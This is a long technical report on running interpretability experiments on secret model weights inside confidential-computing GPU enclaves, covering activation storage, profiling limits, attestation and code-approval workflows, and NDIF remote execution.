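Interpretability projects have stored very large amounts of data even for small models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, mostly those with 2 and 9 billion parameters. To train the autoencoders, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of activations. Moving that much data through one encrypted link at 10 GB/s would take 26 days, and moving it through eight would take more than three days. Saving one set of activations at every layer of Llama 3.1 405B would produce the same volume from only 5.5 billion tokens.

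The simplest way to avoid this is to finish the analysis on the GPU and discard the activations. For each token, a probe can turn the 33 KB from one layer of Llama into a single 4-byte score, reducing the data about 8,000-fold. The developer then has much less to check before anything leaves the enclave. But the researcher has to know in advance what to compute, and testing a new idea means running the model again. At 5,400 tokens per second, running Llama on a billion tokens takes about two days. Reading the 33 TB of saved activations from one layer would take less than two hours with a disk that delivers 5 GB/s, so storing one layer makes sense for data that researchers expect to use repeatedly.

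Many experiments don't need activations from every token. *vLLM-Lens* runs its example lie detector on all tokens for simplicity, but notes that researchers more typically run probes on only some of the generated tokens. If each of the 371 examples in its lie-detection test had 1,000 tokens, GLM-5's activations would take up about 355 GB for all layers, 4.6 GB for one layer, and 4.6 MB for one layer at the last token of each example. Someone searching for the best layer could save activations from all 78 layers for a small sample, then collect a larger dataset from only the best one.

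Sampling also suits sparse autoencoders, since neighbouring tokens in a text often have similar activations. Keeping activations for one token in a hundred would reduce Llama's 33 TB to 330 GB. The model still has to process the whole text, so this saves storage and transfer time but no computation. It would have to process a hundred billion tokens to produce a billion varied training examples.

An autoencoder can also learn from activations as the model produces them, so they never have to leave GPU memory. The model fills a buffer with activations from many texts, and the autoencoder trains on randomly shuffled batches from it, so that similar activations don't arrive together. New activations replace the old ones as training continues. For one layer of GLM-5, a buffer of two million tokens takes up 25 GB and an autoencoder of 131,072 units takes up 26 GB. Together they use 51 GB of the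 384 GB left on eight H200s. If the autoencoder and the buffer are on different GPUs, the activations travel over NVLink, which is far faster than the link to the CPU even when CC mode encrypts the NVLink traffic.

This method gives up the main advantage of stored data, which is that researchers can train a second autoencoder with different settings without running the model again. They can recover some of it by training as many autoencoders on the same stream as fit in memory. They should also save the autoencoder regularly, because a crash would otherwise waste days of computation by the large model. Each 26 GB save would take about three seconds over one encrypted link.

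## How do researchers profile and debug code they cannot observe?

Outside an enclave, a researcher whose autoencoder trains at half the expected speed would run a profiler, a tool that records what the CPU and GPU do over time. If the program crashed or gave wrong results, the researcher could use a debugger to pause it and inspect its memory. CC mode stops most of these tools from inspecting the GPU. Researchers can still measure a lot from the CPU side, but the easiest way to find a bug is usually to reproduce it with a model that doesn't need protection.

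### Why the tools lose sight of the GPU

Full CC mode turns off the GPU's performance counters because they could leak secrets. These counters record events such as memory reads and executed instructions. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, they might show which experts are active and so give clues about the subject of a prompt. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, CC mode also disables JTAG, a hardware interface for testing chips, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the GPU's health.

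A debugger poses a more direct problem, because its purpose is to read memory, and GPU memory holds the weights and prompts in plaintext.

NVIDIA's restrictions are mainly meant to keep the host out. A typical customer owns all the data in the virtual machine, so letting them inspect it would do no harm. An outside researcher, however, must not see the weights, so the model's developer would have to forbid the debugger even if a future driver made it work in CC mode. A profiler's timeline can also reveal secrets, since it shows how many kernels each layer runs and how large they are.

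A technical limitation seems at least as likely as security to explain why NVIDIA restricts GPU timing. Asad and Grunseid believe the reason is again security, because precise times can leak information. But in August 2025, NVIDIA listed the timing function among features that "might be enabled in a future release", separate from those it calls incompatible with CC mode. Programs can also still read the GPU's own clock, which would be an odd gap if NVIDIA wanted to hide precise times.

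### Which tools work?

Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's general profiler, draws a timeline of CPU activity, kernels and copies. Nsight Compute examines a single kernel in detail. Other software, including PyTorch's built-in profiler, collects data from the GPU through a separate library called CUPTI. NVIDIA's debugger is cuda-gdb. Programs can also time their own kernels with CUDA events, markers placed in the GPU's queue before and after the work.

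NVIDIA's statements about these tools have changed over time and don't always agree:

| Date or version | Setting | Works | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, early access | One H100, full CC mode | | Performance counters |
| 2023, early access | One H100, CC-DevTools mode | Nsight Systems tracing, performance counters | |
| February 2024, driver 550.54.15 | One H100 | Nsight Systems tracing, CUPTI, GPU crash dumps | cuda-gdb |
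| August 2025, driver 580.65.06 | One Hopper or Blackwell GPU | No limit on profilers listed | Event timing |
| August 2025, driver 580.65.06 | Eight Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe | | Nsight and other developer tools, event timing |
| October 2025 | CC mode in general | | Nsight Systems; event timing is inaccurate |
| Nsight Systems 2026.6.1 | Some CC configurations, not named | Possibly software tracing | Hardware tracing |
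| Nsight Compute, known issues | Any CC mode | | All profiling |

The sources conflict most on whether Nsight Systems works on a single GPU in CC mode. NVIDIA (2024) listed its tracing as supported when CC mode became generally available, but did not specify whether that meant full CC mode or only CC-DevTools, a mode for profiling. The August 2025 notes exclude profilers only from Protected PCIe. Two months later, NVIDIA (2025) wrote in an operations guide that firewalls block tools such as Nsight Systems in CC mode, with no exception for single GPUs.

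The best practical evidence supports the guide. On B200s with a driver from April 2026, Asad and Grunseid could start Nsight Systems, but its CUDA and CUPTI tracing turned off automatically. They could still trace CPU activity.

Researchers may not be able to trace GPU work inside an enclave, even with the newest version of Nsight Systems. In the *Release Notes* for version 2026.6.1, NVIDIA states that hardware tracing, now the default method, is not supported in virtual machines. Most enclaves are virtual machines, so researchers would depend on an older, software-based method, which the profiler may switch to automatically. They can check which method it used on its diagnostics page, and it would be safer to try GPU tracing on their own driver and hardware before planning a project around it.

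Nsight Compute is more clearly unsupported. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* rules out profiling in "any Confidential Computing mode", which would include CC-DevTools. The update entries in the *Release Notes* for version 2026.4, which go back to early 2025, do not announce support for these modes. Someone who writes a custom attention kernel for an interpretability method will therefore have to tune it outside the enclave.

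The 2024 notes limited developer tools to profiling, with no exception for CC-DevTools, which would rule out debugging with cuda-gdb. The same notes allow crash dumps, which could help after a failure. But a dump can contain parts of GPU memory, so the developer would have to protect it as carefully as the weights.

### A special mode for profiling

CC-DevTools mode lets developers profile a program under conditions close to those of full CC mode. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, encryption and bounce buffers stay on and only the performance counters become accessible. An earlier NVIDIA post about the H100 described the mode as having its "security protections disabled". In both accounts, a program runs through the same steps as in full CC mode, so the profile should show where CC mode slows it. Because the accounts differ on how much protection remains, developers should assume there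 is none.

The host selects the GPU's confidential computing (CC) mode, so a researcher who rents a virtual machine can't turn on CC-DevTools from inside it. A mode change takes effect only after a reset that erases the GPU's memory, so nobody can load secret weights in full CC mode and then switch to CC-DevTools to inspect them.

However, a dishonest host could choose CC-DevTools from the start. In full CC mode, the driver blocks work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. In CC-DevTools, the GPU is marked as ready automatically, so a user who forgot to check the GPU might not notice anything wrong. Attestation protects against this because the GPU's report identifies the mode and the standard check fails. A key management service that requires a valid GPU report will not release the key to the weights.

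Users can also end up in CC-DevTools by accident. In an NVIDIA forum thread called *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user asked whether full CC mode could be used, because the example in the deployment guide set the GPU to CC-DevTools. The answer was yes, but someone who had copied the example would have had a working GPU that failed attestation.

CC-DevTools mode is most useful with an open model. The operator sets the GPU to this mode, the researcher profiles the program with public weights, and the operator switches back to full CC mode for the secret weights. A developer could also supply random weights with the same shape as the secret ones. The arithmetic would take about as long, though a mixture-of-experts model with random weights might distribute tokens among its experts differently. Random weights would still reveal the model's dimensions, so the developer might prefer to have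 its own staff do the profiling.

The profiler has its own faults in this mode. NVIDIA warns that Nsight Systems may crash and lose data when a program that uses the encryption library libcrypto exits. Asad and Grunseid found that traffic between the CPU and GPU passes through this library, so the problem could affect nearly any GPU program in an enclave. To avoid this, the researcher can make the program wait for the GPU just before exiting, or end the recording before the program exits. NVIDIA also doesn't officially support recordings longer than five minutes, so a recording may miss a problem that develops over hours.

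Profiling is harder on eight-GPU Hopper servers. NVIDIA excludes its profilers from Protected PCIe and doesn't mention a CC-DevTools version of it. A researcher could shorten the model to a few layers and profile it on one GPU, but this would leave out the communication between GPUs, which may be causing the problem.

### When the measurements are wrong

CC mode also makes some measurements misleading. Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA events on B200s could give negative times, as if a kernel had finished before it started. A positive but inaccurate time would be a less obvious error and could easily end up in someone's results.

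Software also relies on these times without the user noticing. An autotuner tries several versions of a kernel, times each one and keeps the fastest. If it times them with CUDA events in CC mode, it may keep a slow version. The program still gives correct answers and reports no error, so the researcher might blame encryption for the lost speed. This is why the patched SGLang has an autotuner that times kernels with the GPU's own clock.

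In another case, programs running at the same time on a GPU left it in a faulty state. Asad and Grunseid then measured an overhead of 16% in an early run of a workload whose real overhead was 2%. Rebooting the system fixed the problem, and they now recommend a reboot before every measurement. In an enclave, a reboot also means repeating attestation and reloading the weights, which can take from seconds to almost an hour for a very large model.

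Power consumption can help tell these cases apart. The faulty GPU appeared 100% busy and drew more power than normal while doing less work. When CC mode made the unpatched SGLang wait for copies, the GPU was less busy and drew less power. Utilization and power readings remain available in CC mode, so a researcher who sees low throughput and high power should suspect the GPU's state before blaming encryption.

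Tracing can also distort results. To time individual kernel launches in CC mode, Asad and Grunseid had to turn on what they call GPU debug mode, which added its own overhead. They used those runs only to see where the time went and measured throughput in separate runs. Other researchers should do the same, especially when comparing results from CC-DevTools with those from full CC mode.

### Errors that look like ordinary bugs

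Some functions that CC mode doesn't support return a clear error, but others fail in ways that resemble a mistake in the researcher's code. NVIDIA warns in the August 2025 notes that synchronising a kernel across several GPUs in Protected PCIe fails with an "illegal address" error. Programmers usually get this error when their code reads beyond the end of an array, so they could spend days looking for a memory bug in correct code.

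Certain copies between the CPU and GPU can also fail asynchronously in the same mode. The CPU requests the copy and moves on, so the error appears later, possibly at an unrelated line of code. A common remedy is to make the CPU wait after every kernel launch, using the CUDA setting CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING. This should also help in an enclave, because it doesn't need a debugger or hardware counters, but it makes the program much slower.

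A few features still work in CC mode but lose their benefit. One lets a kernel start before the previous one has finished. Programs that use it give correct results, but the kernels don't overlap as expected. NVIDIA notes that the feature works normally inside CUDA graphs, so switching to eager mode to attach a hook could also slow the program by losing this overlap.

Even NVIDIA's own example programs are an unreliable test of the system. The August 2025 notes list eleven that are expected to fail in CC mode and two more in Protected PCIe. One of those two measures the speed of the links between GPUs, which someone with a slow eight-GPU job would want to check.

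Restarting a program after a crash also needs care. NVIDIA's driver normally closes its connection to the GPU when no program is using it. In CC mode, this destroys the encryption keys, and the GPU has to be reset before it will accept new ones. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded. Without it, a researcher who fixes a typo might have to wait for a reset before trying again.

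### What logs can give away

Programmers often debug by printing values and reading error messages, which works in CC mode because it needs no special access to the GPU. Deciding who may read the output is harder. Printing a layer's weights reveals them directly, and an ordinary error message can reveal the model's design. If a researcher's steering vector has the wrong length, PyTorch will usually report both the vector's length and the model's width. An out-of-memory error typically reports how much memory the program has used, which a reader could use to estimate the model's size.

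Logs can expose the researcher's secrets too. Serving software may record prompts when a request fails, and an error trace may include the text the program was processing. If the developer's staff review every log before releasing it, they could see confidential test questions.

One solution is to decide in advance which messages may leave the enclave. The program could return an error code and the name of the function that failed, but no values, tensor sizes or text. The full log could stay encrypted inside, where someone both sides trust could read it if necessary. This would be enough to find the cause of many crashes, but it would help much less with a steering experiment that runs without errors and has no effect, because the researcher would need to look at the activations.

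Google's Confidential Space, a service that runs packaged programs in confidential virtual machines, offers separate system images for production and debugging. Nobody can log in to a machine running the production image, but the debug image lets the operator log in and inspect the machine, which keeps running after the program ends. By default, only the debug image lets the operator see the program's output, though the program's author can change this. The attestation token shows which image is running, so a developer can write a rule that releases the weights only to the production image.

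This setting is separate from the GPU's. A debug image can run with a GPU in full CC mode, and a production image doesn't prevent the host from setting the GPU to CC-DevTools. The developer's rule therefore has to check both parts of the attestation.

### Measuring from the CPU side

For most performance questions, the simplest substitute for a profiler is to have the program record the time before it starts the job and again after the GPU finishes. This works well for a whole batch of prompts but badly for a single short kernel, because the measurement includes the launch time. With the launch times that Asad and Grunseid measured on one B200, a 5-microsecond kernel would seem to take about 8 microseconds without CC mode and 21 with it, even though the kernel itself ran no slower.

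The GPU's own clock is better for timing short kernels. Code running on the GPU can read a register called globaltimer at the start and end of a calculation and save both values. Researchers can't add code to a closed NVIDIA library, but they could run a tiny kernel before and after a library call to record the time. Capturing the two timing kernels and the library call in one CUDA graph should keep launch delays out of the measurement.

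Asad and Grunseid also recommend CPU-side markers. NVIDIA's NVTX library lets a programmer label parts of a program with names such as "hook at layer 12" or "save activations", and a CPU profiler then shows how long each part took. This is often enough to find a slow section, but the markers can't show whether the GPU was calculating, waiting for another GPU or doing nothing during that time.

CPU measurements can sometimes reveal how data moves between the GPU and the CPU. Asad and Grunseid attached a probe to the decryption function in libcrypto and copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CPU. They counted 17,505 calls, which handled 8.44 GiB in total, or about 517 KB per call. That matched the size of the driver's bounce buffers and confirmed that the data passed through them.

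A visiting researcher usually couldn't run such probes, because they require administrator rights in the virtual machine, and an administrator could also read the weights as they pass through CPU memory. The developer's staff could run the probes instead, or the researcher could run them in an enclave that holds only an open model.

Yin and Wang learned from vLLM's small copies that finding where a program waits doesn't always explain why it waits. Changing one setting at a time and measuring total throughput is slower but more reliable, and it works even when no GPU tools are available.

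### Practising on an open model

An open-weight model can take the place of the secret one while researchers find most of their bugs. Its weights need no protection, so they can use every tool and read every log. A sensible order would be:

1. Run the code with a small open model on an ordinary GPU, using the debugger and both profilers. This catches most programming mistakes.
2. Run it with a large open model of a similar design on an ordinary server. This tests memory use, the division of the model between GPUs and the code that handles its experts.
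3. Run the same model in an enclave in full CC mode. Unsupported functions, inaccurate timers and slow copies should show up here. If the cause of a slowdown isn't clear, repeat the run in CC-DevTools.
4. Run the finished code with the secret model and only the logs that both sides have agreed on.

The third step is worth doing even though the code already works by then, because problems caused by CC mode can't appear in the first two steps, and in the fourth the researcher can no longer see much. A stand-in with hundreds of billions of parameters is realistic, since GLM-5.1 has already run in an enclave with hooks attached.

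The stand-in will still miss some problems. The secret model may have more layers, a different kind of attention or a custom number format. Its developer may run it with private software, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, and a hook written for vLLM may not work with that software. The developer could reduce this risk by publishing the names of the layers a hook can attach to and the format of the data it receives, without revealing how the layers work.

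Scientific mistakes are harder to catch than crashes. A probe that detects lying at layer 40 of an open model might find nothing at layer 40 of the secret model, and the researcher would have to work out whether the secret model represents lying differently or the hook is reading the wrong data. Small models may also lack the behaviour under study, such as awareness of being tested.

Simple checks inside the enclave can distinguish some of these cases without revealing much, because each returns only a pass or a fail. The code could check that the captured activations aren't all zero, that they change when the prompt changes, and that adding a steering vector of zeros leaves the answer the same. Researchers should build in such checks from the start, because adding one later changes the attested code, which both sides then have to approve again.

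## How can research code keep changing when every image is attested?

Attestation identifies one fixed set of software, so every edit produces a new hash that somebody has to check. This works well for a finished benchmark. McCann-Sayles and Verma call this arrangement a verifiable clean room, where both sides agree on a workload and then get proof of exactly what ran. But a researcher exploring a model's activations may edit code many times a day, often in response to the last result. One workaround is to keep the attested image fixed and let it accept new code, but attestation then proves less about that code.

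### What the hash covers

The software inside an enclave is a stack of layers. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues list the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the program that starts its services, the container runtime and the application image, which packages the research code with the libraries it needs. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, so the signed report covers the whole stack.

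Connecting a hash to source code requires a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source into exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the image and compare hashes, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substituted version. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because they record the current time or download the newest version of a library.

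Customers can't rebuild the CPU's microcode or the firmware of its security processor, which are the lowest layers, because Intel and AMD keep the source closed. Trask and colleagues consider this an acceptable risk, partly because every customer gets the same firmware, so the operator of a server can't use it to target one victim.

*OpenPcc* (2026) compares six designs for private inference and finds that none lets an outsider rebuild a complete serving system and match its hash. Three academic prototypes have reproducible builds but cover only part of what a service needs. Apple publishes the images it runs but only some of the source code, and Google and Anthropic publish neither for their designs.

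### One changed line

Suppose a researcher changes the strength of a steering vector from 4 to 6 in one line of Python. On Tinfoil's platform, the change would go through these steps:

1. The researcher rebuilds the application image, which gets a new hash.
2. The enclave's configuration file identifies the image by its hash, as in Tinfoil's template, so this file has to change too.
3. The researcher publishes a new release. An automated workflow computes the enclave's new measurement and signs it, and the measurement goes into Sigstore, a public log.
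4. The researcher moves the running enclave to the new release. Tinfoil's *Understanding Verifiability* describes how the client software then compares the enclave's measurement with the one in the log.

Most of the stack stays the same:

| Layer | Hash after the edit | Who has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| CPU firmware | Same | Nobody |
| Operating system and container runtime | Same | Nobody |
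| GPU firmware and driver | Same | Nobody |
| Application image with the research code | New | The developer's reviewers, and anyone who rebuilds images for them |
| Configuration file and overall measurement | New | The key management service and the client software |

If the build is reproducible, the reviewers can read the changed line, rebuild the image and confirm that nothing else is different. Otherwise, they can't be sure that the new line is the only reason the image changed. The public log doesn't solve this, because Tinfoil lets customers keep the application image private, even though it requires a public configuration file.

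The key management service also needs the new hash, or it won't release the key to the weights. Containment Chamber's *Enclave Operations*, a guide for a small project on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, tells operators to add the new image's hash to the key policies with each release and remove the old one once every instance is up to date. If they forget to remove the old hash, an old version with a known flaw can still get the keys.

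A Nitro enclave also reports a hash of the certificate that signed its image, and this certificate changes only every few years. A key service that checked this hash would accept new images without a policy update, but it could verify only who had signed the code, so the two sides would have to trust whoever holds the signing key.

### Thirty edits in a day

If every edit requires a new image and the enclave holds GLM-5 at one byte per parameter, the researcher's longest delay is approval, which takes 27 minutes, as in the 2024 trial with GPT-2. Rebuilding and publishing the image take two minutes because only the top layer changes. Restarting takes three minutes and attestation ten seconds. A disk that delivers 5 GB/s can load the weights in two and a half minutes.

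| Step | Time per edit | Time for thirty edits |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding and publishing the image | 2 min | 1 h |
| Restarting the virtual machine and GPUs | 3 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Attestation | 10 s | 5 min |
| Loading the weights | 2 min 30 s | 1 h 15 min |
| Approval by both sides | 27 min | 13 h 30 min |
| Total | 34 min 40 s | 17 h 20 min |

Human approval takes up 78% of the total time, and attestation adds very little. Even without approval, the machine steps would take 3 hours and 50 minutes, about half a working day, before the researcher could run anything.

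Approval could be much faster or slower than this. The 27 minutes included agreeing on the computation from scratch, and a reviewer who sees only one changed line might need three minutes. Thirty approvals would then take an hour and a half, less time than the machine steps take. But everyone in the trial was on the same call, and if the researcher had to wait for a reviewer, even one edit could take until the next day. Weight loading could also become the main delay, because vLLM's default loader would take almost an hour per edit if it loaded everything through one GPU.

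Many of these edits don't have to be code changes. If the program reads the layer, the steering vector and its strength from a settings file outside the measured image, the researcher can change them without changing the image's hash. Reviewers would approve the permitted range once.

The program has to check these settings. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a security company's account of a service that uses confidential GPUs, warns developers to validate unmeasured data and never trust it. For GLM-5, the program could accept a layer number from 0 to 77 and reject everything else. A setting that names a file to run would let in unreviewed code.

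### Four ways to let new code in

Researchers can't log in to the enclave and edit its code, because the signed report would no longer match the software. Tinfoil allows remote login only in a debug mode that fails attestation, and Red Hat's confidential containers block commands from the host by default.

New code therefore has to come in through an approved route. The times below use the same assumptions as before, and the last three designs keep the enclave running with the weights loaded:

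| Design | What attestation proves about the research code | Time before a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A new image for each change | Exactly which code started | 35 minutes |
| A fixed image that runs code both sides approve | Both sides approved the code | 27 minutes |
| A fixed image that accepts only listed operations | The code used only those operations | Seconds, if nobody has to review it |
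| A fixed image that accepts any code and checks its outputs | Nothing, except that the outputs passed the check | Seconds |

In the three designs with a fixed image, these proofs also depend on the image enforcing its rules correctly, so the rules need especially careful review.

A fixed image can recover some of the lost proof by hashing every script before running it and adding the hash to a signed record. Intel's TDX has registers for measurements that software makes after startup. Someone reading a published safety score could then check which script produced it. The record by itself wouldn't stop a harmful script from running.

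### How PySyft approves code

PySyft, the software from the 2024 trial and the Gemini pilot, keeps the image fixed and asks both sides to approve each piece of code. Trask and colleagues describe these steps:

1. One side starts an enclave whose measured image contains PySyft. That side pays for the machine and can turn it off, but has no other privileges.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
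3. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
4. Each side uploads its real assets and its code, with secret parts blacked out if necessary.
5. Each side reads the other's code and sends its approval to the enclave.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed in advance.

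This design lets researchers write whatever code they want. In the 2024 trial, they could use any Python code and import any outside package. They also submitted policies stating how the code would use the secret assets and who would receive the output, and both sides could read a log of every action.

Keeping the image fixed saves less than a quarter of the 17 hours, because the reviewers still have to approve all thirty edits. It saves that much only if the enclave stays on. In the 2024 trial, the enclave shut down after delivering the results, so the next script would have had to wait for it to restart and load the weights.

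The design also depends heavily on reviewers noticing dangerous code. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code inside the server's own process, without isolation or any automatic check for dangerous operations. Approved code could therefore take over the whole server, presumably including the part that enforces approvals, without changing the hash from startup. The Gemini pilot used version 0.10, which the advisory doesn't list as affected, but any design that accepts new code needs to isolate it from the program that decides what may run.

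### Can a list of safe operations replace the reviewers?

Trask and colleagues propose an allow-list mainly to keep code secret. A developer may not want an evaluator to read all of its inference code, and the evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. The researchers argue that any secret program consists of smaller functions, which consist of even smaller ones, down to operations such as adding two arrays of numbers. An operation that simple contains no trade secrets and can't send anything over a network.

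The owner can therefore black out the secret lines, and a tool called syft-restrict certifies that those lines call only operations on an agreed list. The other side still reads the rest and approves the code, so using syft-restrict this way doesn't save any approval time. It could save time if both sides agreed in advance to let any code that passes the check run without review.

A fair amount of white-box research would probably pass. Simple probes and steering need only basic arithmetic, and standard PyTorch functions can compute gradients and train a sparse autoencoder.

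Custom kernels are harder to support. A researcher's new CUDA kernel won't be on a list of known functions, so the list can't show whether it is safe. OrigaMI, for example, needed a modified kernel to save attention scores. The Gemini pilot had the same problem because the team couldn't allow-list Google's proprietary functions.

New packages also need a lot of vetting. A package can have thousands of functions, and someone has to examine each one the researcher calls and everything it calls in turn. Harmless-looking functions can be risky. For example, PyTorch's function for loading a saved file can run code hidden in the file if the caller turns off a safety setting.

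Code that contains only listed operations can still leak the weights through its results. For example, it can multiply a weight matrix by one and return the answer, which reveals the matrix without using any network function. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable state attackers, calls the general problem a composition attack, because each operation is permitted and only the combination does harm.

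Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences but list their feasibility for interpretability work as an open question. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or the enclave could run only large kernels that reviewers have already verified. Both would make frequent edits harder, since a new experiment usually changes the order of operations or needs a new kernel.

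An allow-list also can't rule out deceptive hidden code. A developer's blacked-out inference code could use a few comparisons to detect dangerous questions and refuse them, even if the model that customers use would answer. An evaluator could partly guard against this by sending some non-secret questions to both the enclave and the public API and comparing the answers.

### Checking only what comes out

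The fastest option is to let researchers run anything and control what leaves the enclave. To protect model weights, Thiergart and colleagues recommend hardware that limits how fast data can leave, because this works even if nobody notices an attempted theft. At 10 KB per second, sending out GLM-5's 744 GB would take over two years.

Limiting how fast data can leave doesn't protect smaller secrets. The model's width fits in a few bytes, and a thousand test questions of 500 bytes each could leave in 50 seconds. Someone would still have to inspect the outputs, and even then a determined researcher could hide information in the last digits of ordinary-looking scores.

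The limit would also hinder legitimate research. Exporting one layer of GLM-5's activations for a million tokens would take two weeks at 10 KB per second, so researchers could export little more than summaries.

Thiergart and colleagues combine output limits with restrictions on which code can run. In their draft, only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run with direct access to the weights of the most sensitive models. They ban interactive coding environments where code has this access, and the rules explicitly cover interpretability and fine-tuning. Unreviewed code may run elsewhere on the developer's network, but without access to those weights.

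The draft is only version 0.1, and no developer has to follow it. But it suggests how strict developers might become, since security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, though they may not endorse every rule. The rules are meant for a developer's own staff, so outside researchers could hardly expect looser ones. The rules would prohibit an enclave that accepts any code. PySyft's approach could still comply if approval included testing and signing, and so could a tested program with adjustable settings.

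### Writing the code before the session

Researchers can avoid many approvals by finding their mistakes on a mock, an invented stand-in for the secret asset, before they submit anything. Beers and Toner describe how Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code with. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* sets out the same routine for an AI developer's private training data. The evaluator studies the mock, writes the analysis and tests it on the mock before submitting it for review.

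A mock model needs the same functions as the secret one, with the same kinds of inputs and outputs. It can have fewer layers and a different width so that it doesn't reveal the secret model's design. The research code then has to read the width from the model instead of hard-coding it, or it will fail on the secret model. If the evaluator only needs to send prompts and receive text, the developer can name a standard interface instead of providing a mock.

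If 24 of the 30 edits fix bugs that show up on the mock, only six have to go through the full cycle. At 34 minutes and 40 seconds each, those six take about three and a half hours, compared with more than 17 for all 30. But a mock with invented weights can't show which layer represents lying or how strongly to steer it, so edits that depend on those findings need the real model. Adjustable settings would help more with these edits, because the researcher could try another layer or strength without asking for approval again.

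## Could remote execution replace the enclave?

Remote execution could replace the enclave for research in which the developer is allowed to see the tests. The model stays on its host's ordinary servers, researchers send experiments to it over the internet, and the host sends back the results. Researchers never receive the weights, and the GPUs run without CC mode. But the host can read every prompt, and researchers have to trust that it is running the model it claims to run.

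The main working example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, for running experiments on open-weight models. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe the service and NNsight, the Python library for writing those experiments. They wanted to make large models accessible to academics, who mostly study small ones. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

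### From a script to a result

In one of the paper's examples, a three-line experiment changes a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It sets three neurons to 10, which makes the model invert its answer and produce "lie" instead of "truth", for instance. On NDIF, the experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher's laptop loads an empty copy of the model, which contains the names of the layers and the sizes of their data but no weights.
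2. The researcher writes the edit and marks the final output to be saved. Nothing runs yet. NNsight records the operations as an intervention graph. A connection called a getter takes the numbers entering the layer, an operation sets three of them to 10, and a setter puts the result back into the model.
3. NNsight can check the graph with fake data that has the right dimensions but no values. This catches mistakes such as a vector of the wrong length.
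4. NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a text format, and sends it to NDIF.
5. NDIF queues the request and passes it to a copy of the model that is already in GPU memory. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph.
6. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches the edited layer, a hook runs that part of the graph, and the model continues with the changed numbers. If each GPU holds only some of the numbers, NDIF gathers them for the edit and splits them up again afterwards.
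7. The server deletes intermediate values once no other operation needs them. The laptop downloads only the saved output, and the next user gets the unmodified model.

The graph can't contain a loop, so an edit can depend only on numbers the model has already computed. As Blum and colleagues point out, the server also has to keep reads and edits in order, because a later edit may depend on an earlier read.

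NNsight has apparently become more flexible since the paper. According to the November 2026 README for nnsight 0.8.4, users write ordinary Python, including loops, and their code runs interleaved with the model. If the server now runs users' Python directly, the host needs stronger isolation than it did for a graph of known operations.

### What NDIF offers

NDIF is free, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF runs on the Delta computing cluster at the University of Illinois. According to its front page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, its largest model is Llama 3.1 405B and the project reaches more than 100 universities and labs.

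NDIF also hosts DeepSeek-R1 models. An unofficial copy of another NDIF front page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists the full 671-billion-parameter version, along with one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four older, smaller A40s each. If that is right, the H200 server has 1,128 GB of memory and can't hold both of the largest models at once at their usual precision, because Llama needs 810 GB and DeepSeek needs 671 GB. Kimi K3 wouldn't fit even at half a byte per parameter. This limit is specific to NDIF's hardware, since a developer would already have servers that can run its own model.

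### Is it really full speed?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a server of their own. They timed activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one prompt into another, on 32 examples:

| Model | Own server, loading | Own server, each run | NDIF, set-up | NDIF, each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 1.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.4 s | 0.63 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 1.89 s | 0.4 s | 2.74 s |
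| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.33 s | 0.5 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 1.99 s | 0.7 s | 2.37 s |

NDIF saves time because the model is already loaded, but each run takes 0.4 to 0.9 seconds longer. A researcher running Llama 3.1 70B on their own server would make up the loading time after 114 runs. The paper states that remote execution is faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. But its own table shows NDIF is faster from 1.3 billion parameters if loading time is included, and slower at every size if it is excluded.

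The extra time comes mainly from communication, so it matters little for long jobs. In a ten-hour job, an extra second is negligible, while the 33 to 38% that CC mode added to runs with hooks would mean more than three extra hours. Researchers can also reduce communication by combining many runs in a single request, which NNsight calls a session.

Remote execution doesn't remove the slowdown that tools such as vllm-lens cause by requiring eager mode. Faster tools, including DMI, are available for ordinary servers. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that DMI's overhead is less than 7%.

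Users who share a model may also have to wait for each other. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, because NDIF processed their requests one after another. A long training session could therefore delay every request queued behind it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to combine requests from several users in one pass, as vllm-lens already does.

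### Fine-tuning from a distance

NNsight can also train an adapter remotely. The paper's sample code sends a whole LoRA training loop to NDIF as one session. The server creates the adapter next to Llama 3.1 70B, trains it and returns it to the researcher. The paper gives no timings for this.

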